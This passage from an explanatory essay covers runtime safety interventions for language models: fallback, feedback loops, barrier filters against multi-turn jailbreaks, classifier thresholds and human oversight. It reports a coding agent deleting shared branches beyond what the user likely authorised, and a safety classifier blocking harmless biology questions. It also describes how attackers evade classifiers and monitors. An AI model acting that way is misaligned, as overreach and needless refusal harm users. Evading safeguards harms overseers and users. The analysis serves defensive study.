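| Fable 5.1's internal reasoning | No |

Opus 4.8 cannot read Fable 5.1's reasoning, so the API removes it. Opus 4.8 then has a record of what Fable 5.1 did but not of why the old login format has to stay. In the third file it finds code that appears to do nothing and deletes it. The tests pass because none of them covers the mobile app, and the next morning the app's users can't log in. A stronger model without that information could have made the same mistake, so Opus 4.8's lower capability need not be the cause.

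Anthropic tells developers to remove an interrupted tool call from the conversation before the next request if their own software was meant to run it. If the company's software had run the call as soon as it arrived and changed a file, Opus 4.8 would have no record of the change.

For about an hour after the switch, the API sends requests in the same conversation straight to Opus 4.8. This avoids repeated attempts that the classifier would probably block, but Opus 4.8 also ends up writing the harmless release notes. These responses list Opus 4.8 as the model but don't contain the marker that recorded the original switch, so a program that looks only for the marker would wrongly attribute them to Fable 5.1.

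Anthropic also does not guarantee that the conversation will stay with Opus 4.8 for the full hour. The API may try Fable 5.1 again at any time, so work on the login system could switch between models more than once before the repair is finished.

The company can reduce the risk by having the agent record important decisions in visible text, such as "keep the old login format because the mobile app uses it". Asking for a running log of the model's reasoning can trigger the classifier against reasoning extraction, so Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation or a summary of actions instead. The company could also leave fallback off for this task, so that a flag stops the work and an engineer can check the two finished files before anyone touches the others.

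## Feedback loops that adjust the intervention

A control loop measures a model's behaviour, sets an intervention based on the result, then measures again and adjusts the intervention. Fallback, by contrast, follows a fixed rule, and the software does not check whether switching models helped.

Engineers divide a loop into four parts. The target is the behaviour the operator wants, and the sensor measures the actual behaviour. The controller selects an action based on the difference between the wanted and actual behaviour, and the actuator carries it out.

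| Part | Heating | Chatbot | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 20°C | A set level of caution in answers about medicines | No pointless repetition of commands |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Classifier that scores each answer | Software that compares recent tool calls and results |
| Controller | Thermostat | Rule that sets the strength of a reminder | Rule that decides when to interrupt |
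| Actuator | Boiler | Software that edits the next prompt | Software that adds a note to a tool's result or blocks a call |

A one-off filter, such as a classifier that stops an answer, also has a sensor, a rule and an actuator, but its next decision doesn't depend on how well the last one worked. Software that rewrites an answer, checks the new version and rewrites it again is a loop, because the result of the check affects the next rewrite.

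Feedback loops run on very different time scales. Software can adjust the intervention after every token, as ATLAS-RTC does when it re-estimates the risk of a broken format, or after each turn of a conversation. Over a deployment, staff may count false positives for a few weeks, reset a classifier's threshold and count again, although their earlier changes will have altered the system that produces the new data.

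### How a correction can make things worse

Suppose the travel assistant's answers about medicines are 10 points too casual on some scale of caution. Let e(t) be the error at turn t, with negative values meaning too cautious. If the software corrects a fraction k of the error at once, then

e(t+1) = (1 − k) e(t)

The error shrinks if 1 − k lies between −1 and 1, so the loop settles for any k between 0 and 2. At k = 1.2 each correction is 20% too large, but the error still nearly disappears within a few turns.

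Now suppose the classifier runs in the background and its scores arrive one turn late. The software then corrects the previous error:

e(t+1) = e(t) − k e(t−1)

Trying a solution of the form e(t) = λ^t gives λ² − λ + k = 0, so

λ = (1 ± √(1 − 4k)) / 2

For k up to 1/4, both values of λ are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the error fades without oscillating. Above 1/4 they are complex, so the error oscillates, and the size of the swings is multiplied by √k each turn. The swings die out if k is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

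| Turn | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1.2, corrected at once | 10 | −2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| k = 1.2, one turn late | 10 | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 |

In the delayed case, the assistant first recommends malaria tablets without mentioning side effects. By turn 3 the loop has made it so cautious that it won't say whether the airport pharmacy sells sun cream. The loop then detects the excess caution and loosens its restrictions, and by turn 6 the assistant discusses doses more casually than it did at the start. The classifier scores every answer correctly, and the swings come entirely from the delay and the size of the corrections.

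The operator could wait for each score before continuing, or choose a smaller k. At k = 0.2 the delayed errors are 10, 10, 8, 6, 4.4. The correction is stable but slow, and many conversations would end before it finished. The operator only partly controls k, which also depends on how strongly the model responds to a reminder, and that can vary with the model and the conversation.

### A controller from industry

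Proportional correction, in which the correction is a fixed multiple k of the error, also cannot fully cancel a constant disturbance. If a customer's jokes push the tone off target by w every turn, the immediate loop settles at an error of w/k. With w = 1 and k = 0.5, the answers stay 2 points off target however long the conversation lasts.

A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller adds two terms to proportional control. The integral term sums past errors, so a small but persistent error eventually produces a large correction. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and reduces overshoot.

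Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, applied this idea to activation steering. Their steps are the model's layers, not turns of a conversation. At layer k, the error r(k) is an ordinary steering direction, such as the one from toxic to harmless text. The correction is

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i Σ_{j<k} r(j) + K_d (r(k) − r(k−1))

Suppose the errors at three successive layers are 5, 4 and 2, and the three gains are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. The correction at the third layer is 1 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.8.

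Nguyen and colleagues show that common steering methods are proportional controllers and leave a residual error if the disturbance persists. They prove that adding an integral term keeps the loop stable if q + Mh < 1, where q limits how much of the error survives each layer under proportional correction, M limits how strongly a layer amplifies a change, and h is the integral gain. If q is 0.8 and M is 2, the condition holds when h is below 0.1. Even in a stable loop, the integral term can cancel only the part of a disturbance that steering can reach.

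They tested toxicity on 1,000 prompts, averaging over ten runs. The middle column shows the same steering method without the two extra terms.

| Measure | No steering | Proportional steering | PID steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic answers, Gemma2-2B | 4.17% | 0.68% | 0.51% |
| Toxic answers, Llama3-8B | 5.80% | 1.21% | 0.72% |
| General knowledge (MMLU), Gemma2-2B | 53.1% | 51.8% | 51.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU), Llama3-8B | 65.3% | 64.2% | 64.5% |

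Steering itself accounts for most of the improvement. On Gemma, the further gain from the PID terms was smaller than the reported variation between runs. In the experiments, a high integral gain could make results unstable when the proportional gain was low, but a small derivative term usually fixed this.

The formula for r(k) uses only averages over training examples, so developers run the feedback loop while they calculate the corrections. The deployed model then applies the same corrections to every request. The deployed system has no control loop in the sense used here, because nothing measures the live answer and adjusts the steering.

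### Barrier functions

Engineers use PID controllers to reduce an error and barrier functions to keep a system out of dangerous states. *ShieldNN* (2020), a paper on neural controllers, states the classical result that if the system starts in a safe state, it always stays safe.

Let h(x) be a score that is zero or more in every safe state x. One common way to get the guarantee is to require

dh/dt ≥ −αh

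so that h can fall only slowly near the boundary. For a robot approaching a wall, h could be its distance from the wall. If α is 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 5 metres per second from 10 metres away, but only 1 metre per second from 2 metres away, so it never hits the wall. As the survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) explains, a safety filter makes the smallest change to a command that satisfies the condition. If the robot's planner asks for 3 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres, the filter reduces the speed to 1.

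Conversations seem to need something similar, because an attacker can spread a harmful request over several turns that each look harmless. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) argues that current classifiers lack a mechanism for keeping a conversation safe from one turn to the next.

*Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) describes a barrier for whole conversations. One small network summarises the conversation so far as a list of 768 numbers, called the state. Another takes the state and the user's new message and predicts how a judge would score the model's reply for safety. The barrier score is the predicted probability of an unsafe reply minus the predicted probability of the most likely safe score. If these are 40% and 45%, the barrier score is −0.05. A negative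 score means safe here, unlike in the robot example. The software blocks the message if the barrier score plus a margin η is zero or more.

The researchers trained the networks on automated attacks against GPT-3.5-turbo, with GPT-4o as the judge. They then tested the filter on other models, including Llama-3-8B:

| Measure | No filter | η = 0 | η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, range over three methods | 40.5–45.0% | 12.0–36.0% | 4.0–18.0% |
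| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.0% | 64.5% | 46.7% |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 7.8% | 8.7% | 9.6% |

The stricter margin blocked many more attacks, but it lowered the model's general-knowledge score by nearly a third. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to the filter blocking unfamiliar questions that arrived without any earlier conversation. A travel assistant would get many such questions, since most conversations start with one.

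Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) later tested the barrier filter against a wider set of attacks in *TRACE*, which compares six existing defences with their own. The best of the six let through an average of 31.4% of attacks, compared with 74.9% without a defence, so the barrier filter let through at least 31.4%. Miah and colleagues had an interest in outperforming these defences, and they used different attacks and judges from the original tests, but their result suggests that the lowest rates in those tests may not hold in others.

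Barriers can also work within a single answer. *BarrierSteer* (2026) describes a system that steers the model's activations away from a learned boundary while it generates text. Replacing the neural networks that define the boundary with linear probes more than tripled the rate of harmful answers. Using the boundary only to trigger a fixed correction also worked much worse than the full method, so both the detection and the choice of correction mattered.

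### Rebuilding the prompt when uncertainty jumps

Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, used a loop to help models that lose track of a task when the user reveals it gradually. The sensor is entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

In the earlier toy example, the probabilities 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7% have an entropy of about 0.27. The flatter set, 73.6%, 16.4% and 10.0%, has an entropy of 0.75. ERGO averages the entropy over all the tokens in an answer and compares it with the previous answer's average. If the average has risen by more than a threshold, the model rewrites all the user's messages as one prompt, a fresh copy of the model answers it, and the conversation continues from there.

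The researchers split each task, such as writing code or querying a database, into about six pieces and gave five models one piece at a time. GPT-4o averaged 79.2 out of 100 when it received the whole task at once, 51.4 when it received the pieces, and 75.6 when it received the pieces with ERGO. It averaged 57.4 when each turn repeated all the earlier pieces without ERGO. ERGO's average relative gain across all models and tasks was 56.6%.

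It is unclear how much of this came from the resets. Khalid and colleagues took the scores without ERGO from an earlier study instead of rerunning those tests. They report that GPT-4o went through about 51 pieces per reset. If that figure covers all its conversations, resets occurred in roughly one conversation in eight or nine and could have raised the average by at most about 12 points, not 24. The rest might come from differences between the two sets of runs.

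A comparison on Llama 3.1-8B gives better evidence that timing matters. On a task that required calls to other software, ERGO's resets raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for resets at fixed intervals and 4.5 for random ones. ERGO also needed the fewest resets. Removing the threshold, so that any rise in entropy triggered a reset, produced more resets but no better results. Each rewrite can lose details, and ERGO also discards the assistant's earlier answers. If the travel assistant had suggested three hotels and the customer replied "the second one", the rebuilt prompt might not identify which hotel the customer meant.

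### Reminders for running agents

Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, tested whether short messages could help coding agents that get stuck. Their software detects patterns such as three identical tool calls in a row, repeated failures without an attempt to fix the cause, or a long series of similar actions. It usually responds by adding a message to the tool's result, and the agent then chooses its next action. It can also block an edit to a file that the agent has not opened.

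A pilot on 30 tasks found little change in the number of successful repairs. The main study tested three models on 90 bugs in three programming languages, running each combination of bug, model and type of help once, for 1,350 runs in total. A substantive response means the agent addressed the problem and did not merely stop the flagged behaviour.

| Help given | Repairs that passed, out of 270 | Substantive responses to a valid trigger |
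|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | Not measured |
| Reminder describing the problem | 105 | 67.8% |
| Reminder with standard advice | 104 | 59.2% |
| Reminder in a structured format | 99 | 52.6% |
| Advice written by a second model | 103 | 56.1% |

The agents often changed course after a message, but they didn't fix noticeably more bugs. With the simplest reminder, they fixed 15 bugs they had missed without it and failed on 11 they had fixed without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

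Some agents would also have changed course without help. In the pilot, one model running without reminders repeated a call three times and moved on immediately each time. With reminders, it moved on immediately after only 58% to 89% of repeated calls, though the numbers were small. The response rates in the table therefore don't show how many changes the messages caused.

The sensor also made mistakes. A judge model considered 700 of 1,841 triggers invalid for the most common pattern, a long series of similar actions. When a second model wrote the advice, the software often intervened at every step, up to 30 times in a row. A reminder could also interrupt a sensible recovery. In one pilot task, an agent without reminders installed a missing package. With reminders, the agent first tried to write code that avoided the package, and installed it only after more failures.

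### Why the guarantees transfer poorly

Hu and colleagues prove that a conversation stays safe if their barrier condition holds for every possible next message. With the filter on GPT-4o, one attack method still succeeded 26% of the time. The proof may be correct, but it is about a learned model of conversations, and the researchers had to assume that their training attacks included the worst possible messages.

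For the robot, distance and speed are nearly all that matters, and instruments can measure both. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the state of a dialogue is only partly observable. The model could reply differently to two conversations with similar 768-number summaries, but the filter would treat them alike.

The sensor is a model and can make mistakes. The barrier, like any classifier threshold, limits only the predicted score. Training on another model's judgements can also pass on that model's mistakes.

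Users adapt as well, and an attacker can keep rewording a request until the classifier misses it. According to *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026), real attacks often produce activations unlike those in the training data, and the learned correction is weak on such activations.

The model may also react to the correction in ways the operator did not intend. Unlike a boiler, which can only turn on or off, a language model interprets a reminder as more text. It may start discussing the reminder, which users have complained about with Claude, or abandon a good plan, as the coding agent did.

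*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) states that its guarantee holds only where the safety score changes smoothly and control over the first token still affects that score. The paper describes its allowance for disturbances as "a model-based certificate rather than an empirical claim".

Operators don't need a proof to benefit from a control loop. Hu and colleagues' filter reduced successful attacks on every model they tested, and such a reduction is valuable when no single failure is catastrophic. This is a good reason to use a loop that has outperformed the same system without it in a controlled trial, but not to rely on the loop to block help with weapons, where one failure could be catastrophic.

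Averages can also hide the instability that loops introduce. In the delayed example with k = 1, the errors are 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 and then repeat. The average error is zero, but four answers in every six are 10 points off target. An operator testing a loop therefore has to look at both the average score and how individual conversations develop.

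## What an intervention needs beyond a good measurement

Suppose a classifier detects requests for help with fraud almost perfectly. It seems to follow that the system should block whatever the classifier flags, but that conclusion depends on several further premises:

- A rule forbids what the classifier detects.
- A flagged request is likely enough to be harmful to justify the cost of a mistake.
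- Blocking the request reduces the harm.
- The system can act before the harm happens.
- The system responds safely when the classifier breaks down.
- Someone has the authority to set the rule and to undo a wrong decision.

None of these follows from the classifier's accuracy. Even the match between rule and detector can fail, as it sometimes does in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its "auto mode", a classifier approves or blocks risky commands in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of the code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies.

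Auto mode's rule depends on both what is dangerous and what the user has authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission, so a better detector of dangerous commands would not fix those misses.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it flags on average 0.95 harmful ones and about 50 harmless ones, so a flagged request has a 1.9% chance of being harmful.

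That is half the false positive rate of the example in the first section, yet about 98% of the flags are still wrong.

It may still be right to act on them. Making fifty mistakes could be acceptable to stop one attack on a hospital, but not to stop one rude poem.

### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C the cost of acting on a harmless request, H the harm that a harmful one would do, and r the share of that harm that the action removes. Acting on a harmful request saves rH, and acting on a harmless one costs C. On average, acting does more good than harm if

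p r H > (1 − p) C

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C / (C + rH)

With C = 1, H = 100 and r = 0.5, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The flagged requests in the example average 1.9%, so blocking all of them does slightly more harm than good. Mistaken blocks cause 50 units of harm, while blocking prevents 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 = 47.5 units. Blocking would break even if r were about 53%.

| Share of harm removed (r) | Act if the probability of harm exceeds |
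|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 0% | 100% (never act) |

The operator could block the higher-scoring requests among the 51 and let the others through. But a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of harm, so the operator first has to check how often requests with that score are harmful in live traffic.

A milder action can justify a lower threshold even if it removes less harm. If passing a request to a weaker model causes a harmless user a loss of only 0.1 and removes 20% of the harm, the threshold falls to about 0.5%.

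A very large H also lowers the threshold. If H were a million, with C and r as before, it would be worth blocking requests with a two-in-a-million chance of harm. This is roughly the argument for Anthropic's broad biology filter. However, no value of H can justify an action that removes no harm. Downgrading the question "What is protein?", as Fable 5 did in its launch week, prevents nothing by itself, since school textbooks have the answer. Anthropic can defend that downgrade only as part of its safety margin against attempts to trick the classifier.

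### Whether the action reduces harm

We can't infer r from a detector's accuracy. The classifier that Anthropic trained against the Amazon researchers' technique blocks it almost every time. But Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for the researchers, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. An attacker blocked by Fable 5 could use one of those models instead, so blocking that particular request prevents very little harm. Blocking the technique may still help if someone could have developed it into something more dangerous.

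The value of r also depends on the attacker. In the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic judges that its new biology safeguards significantly reduce the risk from novel weapons, but that a well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting the model's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. A classifier on Anthropic's servers has no effect on a stolen copy running elsewhere.

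To estimate r, a test needs a comparison without the safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test by the firm Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude models running auto mode. This result is only weak evidence for auto mode, because very few of the attacks succeeded without it. On average, 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed and no additional safeguards.

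A randomised comparison gives a better estimate. The operator takes users whose requests the classifier has flagged, applies the intervention to a random half, and measures harm in the same way in both halves. Then

r = 1 − (harm with the intervention) / (harm without it)

Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so a large enough difference in harm is probably due to the intervention. The operator should assign users, not single messages, because a blocked user may rephrase the request and get it through. The operator should also count harm that happens outside the chat. Otherwise it would count the intervention as a success when a fraudster switches to another company's model.

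Such trials need a lot of traffic. In the example, collecting 10,000 flags takes about two million requests, and only about 187 of the flagged requests are harmful, or roughly 93 in each half. Suppose harm follows in 93 cases without the intervention and 47 with it. The estimate of r is then 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 64%. That interval includes the break-even value of 53%, so the operator still would not know whether to block.

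An operator could study volunteers on a controlled exercise, since letting half of all flagged weapons requests through would be unethical. In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, seven chemists worked on a chemical-weapons exercise with the model and three with only the internet, and outside experts graded the results. That design measures how much the model helps. Adding a group that used the model with its safeguards on would show how much of that help the safeguards remove.

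Most of the available evidence is weaker. Anthropic compared Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade them for harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. If the sessions were otherwise alike, auto mode would remove about 62% of this harm.

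The two groups of users may have differed, since nobody assigned them to a mode at random. People who work on live databases might prefer manual approval and also have more serious accidents whichever mode they use. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it could mislead if the safety systems flag sessions differently in the two modes. Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users on August 14. Changing the default for a random half of them first would have allowed a fair comparison, even if some people then switched modes.

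### What current guardrails cost

False positives, delays and computing costs are easier to measure than r. Wizwand's *Safety Guardrail Classification on 630-scenario real-world benchmark (independent set)*, a leaderboard from May 2026, shows how much the first two can vary:

| Guardrail | Harmless cases flagged | Harmful cases missed | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrust v0.5 | 2.1% | 6.4% | 2 ms |
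| AgentTrust v0.5 with a language model as judge | 4.8% | 0.3% | 9 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3, a general language model | 3.2% | 1.7% | 1,271 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails running on DeepSeek-V3 | 98.4% | 0% | 4,315 ms |

NeMo Guardrails had no misses in this test because it flagged nearly every input. The delays matter most for agents, since they add up across tool calls. Over 50 calls, the fastest guardrail would add a tenth of a second and the slowest more than three and a half minutes.

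Anthropic's weapons classifiers, which run a lightweight check first, now use much less compute than before. Auto mode also starts with a quick yes-or-no check, then runs a slower one that reasons about whatever the first check flags.

Anthropic tested these stages on 10,000 real commands from its employees and a separate set of 52 dangerous ones. The quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless commands. Adding the slower check reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous commands that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Because the 17% is based on only 52 cases, the true share could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

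It also depends heavily on the test. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test on 253 actions, from scenarios that varied in task scope and risk. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the others. Some of the misses may have been edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier. Among the kinds of action that do reach the classifier, auto mode still missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked.

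How much a false positive disrupts a task depends on what the system does next. When auto mode blocks an action, it sends the agent the reason, and the agent usually finds another way to do the task. Anthropic says a false positive leads to a single retry. If every block ended the session, even a 0.4% false positive rate would make long tasks unreliable.

Fable 5 had a much higher error rate in some subjects. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test from launch month, put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to the model through Claude Code:

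| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The overall rate of 36% is consistent with Anthropic's report that over 95% of sessions involved no fallback, because half of these questions came from biology, chemistry and medicine. But the average across all sessions does not show how little use the model was to a biology student.

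Anthropic deliberately accepted "overly broad safeguards" so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that good and bad uses are hard to separate in biology. Vaccine researchers may have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

In August, after Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no miss rate, so users can't tell whether the classifier now protects less well.

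### When the check is late or broken

An accurate measurement is of little use if it comes after the harm. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two filtering modes for customers of its Azure OpenAI service. By default, the service checks each chunk of text before releasing it, which Microsoft recommends for chatbots in regulated industries. With the asynchronous filter, users see text sooner, but the customer's software may have to remove text they have already read.

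The operator also has to decide what happens if the check does not run. A system that fails open lets requests through unchecked, while one that fails closed stops them. An October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes a system that failed open when the filter was down or too slow. The request still completed with the usual success code, and only an error message inside the response showed that the text was unfiltered. A developer who did not look for that message would have treated unchecked answers as checked.

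The threshold formula also applies to this choice. Without the classifier, the operator knows only that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful. That is 0.01%, far below the 2% threshold, so failing open is better in the example. Failing closed is better only if H is more than about 20,000 times C, as it might be for help with a biological weapon. The case for failing closed is also stronger if attackers can detect or cause an outage, because harmful requests would then make up a larger share of the traffic.

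During an outage, operators could also choose an option between the two, such as sending every request to a weaker model, or answering questions while suspending tools that can delete files or spend money. Auto mode has a similar fallback for when the agent and the classifier get stuck. It stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is present, Anthropic's software ends the process.

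### Authority, appeals and exemptions

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. It was clear who had the authority to impose and lift the controls, but Anthropic had no way to apply them only to foreign nationals.

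Authority is often less clear within companies. ISACA's article on runtime control argues that the security team should set the thresholds, the platform team should run the checks, and application teams should connect their agents to them. It warns that control breaks down if any team leaves the job to the others.

Suppliers usually keep some decisions for themselves. Microsoft let customers adjust how severe content had to be before its filters blocked it, but only approved customers could turn the filters off. In auto mode, a user cannot authorise the agent to send secrets outside the company. Anthropic says the user must instead leave auto mode or run the command personally, which at least makes it clear who made the decision.

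An appeal lets a user contest a block. If about 50 of every 51 flags are wrong, appeals can show the operator which harmless requests the classifier keeps catching, but they are a biased sample because many blocked users give up or go elsewhere. Attackers can use appeals to find the classifier's boundary. Appeals may also come too late to help the user. Anthropic invites feedback on Fable 5's biology safeguards, and that feedback can improve the next classifier, but the blocked question still goes unanswered.

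An exemption removes a check in advance for people the operator has vetted. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to give a small number of life scientists a version that dropped the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the cybersecurity ones. It has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program with more permissive biology safeguards.

The formula shows why exemptions can make sense. If a block does 20 units of damage to a vaccine researcher's work instead of 1, and H and r stay the same, the threshold rises from 2% to about 29%. Vetting should also lower p. But exempt accounts are more valuable to steal, so Anthropic includes access controls for exemptions among its protections. Exemptions also don't help students and independent researchers who cannot get one.

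### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes some of this authority a legal requirement for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capabilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
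- remain aware of the tendency to trust its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely

Article 26 also requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also covers providers based outside the EU if they place AI systems on the EU market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out.

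These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to the National Law Review, it moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. These include systems for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, the date for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, moved back 12 months to August 2, 2028. The travel assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but a tool the same company used to rank job applicants probably would.

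An approval button does not guarantee effective oversight. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than usual.

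*Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a post on a European Commission forum that also promotes an open-source tool, argues that oversight of agents has to work action by action. An agent might read data, export it and then delete it, steps that can each look harmless but together amount to theft. The post proposes that software score every action and send only the doubtful ones to a person. One commenter replies that the first question should be why the agent had all three permissions.

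Anthropic's figures suggest that people also need decisions worth their attention. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to object to, but a person who reviews one plan is more likely to think about it than a person who clicks through 50 commands.

### Acting before the evidence is in

A critic could object that waiting for causal evidence leaves people exposed to harm. If a chatbot may be encouraging a teenager's suicidal thoughts, an unfinished trial is a poor reason to do nothing.

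An operator can apply the formula without waiting for a trial by using its best estimate of r. If H is 10,000 and C is 1, an action that removes only 5% of the harm is worth taking when the chance of harm exceeds 0.2%. Sometimes the mechanism is clear without a trial. Blocking a command to delete a database prevents that deletion, although the agent may find another way to delete the database.

The objection is weaker when the action itself could do harm, because acting without evidence would then put people at risk too. Ending a conversation with a suicidal user might prompt him to call a friend, or it might leave him alone when he is most at risk. If ending the conversation makes things worse on average, r is negative, and a larger H makes the action more harmful.

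An operator can often act and learn at the same time by comparing two plausible interventions. For example, it could send half of its distressed users to a more careful model and keep the other half on the original model but add a message about a helpline. Everyone would get some protection. The operator would learn which intervention reduces harm more and could adopt it, but it wouldn't learn how much either reduces harm compared with doing nothing.

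Anthropic's handling of biology in Fable 5 is a reasonable example of acting first and correcting later. It blocked almost everything in June and narrowed the block in August. Anthropic says that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. Its claim that the safeguards reduce the risk of novel weapons remains a judgement, and for events this rare and terrible there may never be anything better. Destructive commands and phishing requests are common enough to count, so an operator that has blocked them for a year without a comparison group could have used one to find out whether the blocking works.

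## How intervention changes the evidence about a model

Suppose a filter replaces a model's dangerous answer with a refusal, and the log records only the refusal. The user is safer, and the log accurately shows how the deployed system responded. But it would mislead anyone using it to judge the model, which wrote the dangerous answer. Developers, auditors and courts may need to know about the system or the model.

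### Four parts of evidence integrity

Evidence integrity is the degree to which records of a system's behaviour are complete, unaltered, traceable to a known configuration and repeatable. An intervention can damage any one of these properties without affecting the others.

| Part | What a good record contains | How an intervention can damage it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every request and answer, including those the system stopped | A classifier ends an answer after two sentences, so the rest never exists |
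| Unaltered | The text as it was at the time | Software saves a rewritten question over the original |
| Traceable | The model, instructions, classifiers and thresholds behind each answer | A task moves from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, and the log credits all of it to Fable 5 |
| Repeatable | Enough detail to rerun the request under the same conditions | The developer narrows a classifier, so a question that triggered fallback in June gets a normal answer in August |

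A repeated test need not match the first word for word, because the system draws tokens at random. If 19 in 20 answers name Berlin, a rerun should name Berlin about as often.

The travel company could keep a copy of every answer its customers received and still not know which version of a classifier was running. Careful record-keeping would fix that, but the records still couldn't include answers the model never produced.

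### The outcome nobody observes

Statisticians describe this gap with potential outcomes. Let Y_i(1) be what happens after request i with the intervention, and Y_i(0) what happens without it. If D_i is 1 when the system intervenes and 0 when it does not, the operator observes

Y_i = D_i Y_i(1) + (1 − D_i) Y_i(0)

The effect of the intervention on that request is Y_i(1) − Y_i(0), but only one of the two terms can be observed. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on algorithms that support human decisions, makes the same point and criticises prediction methods that treat decisions and outcomes as independent.

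Suppose the travel assistant refuses some questions about mixing medicines with alcohol. In this invented table, 1 means that the customer comes to harm:

| Customer | Refused? | Harm if refused | Harm if answered | Harm in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carla | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| David | No | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The refusal protected Anna and made no difference to Ben, but their records are identical. Comparing refused customers with the others does not isolate the refusal's effect either, because the classifier did not refuse customers at random and those it refused were probably riskier.

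An operator can run Anna's question again without the filter and read the answer. This is an advantage over medicine, where a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The rerun shows what the model might have written, but not what Anna would have done after reading it. A court therefore cannot determine by rerunning the model whether an automatic stop would have prevented a death.

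### Selective labels

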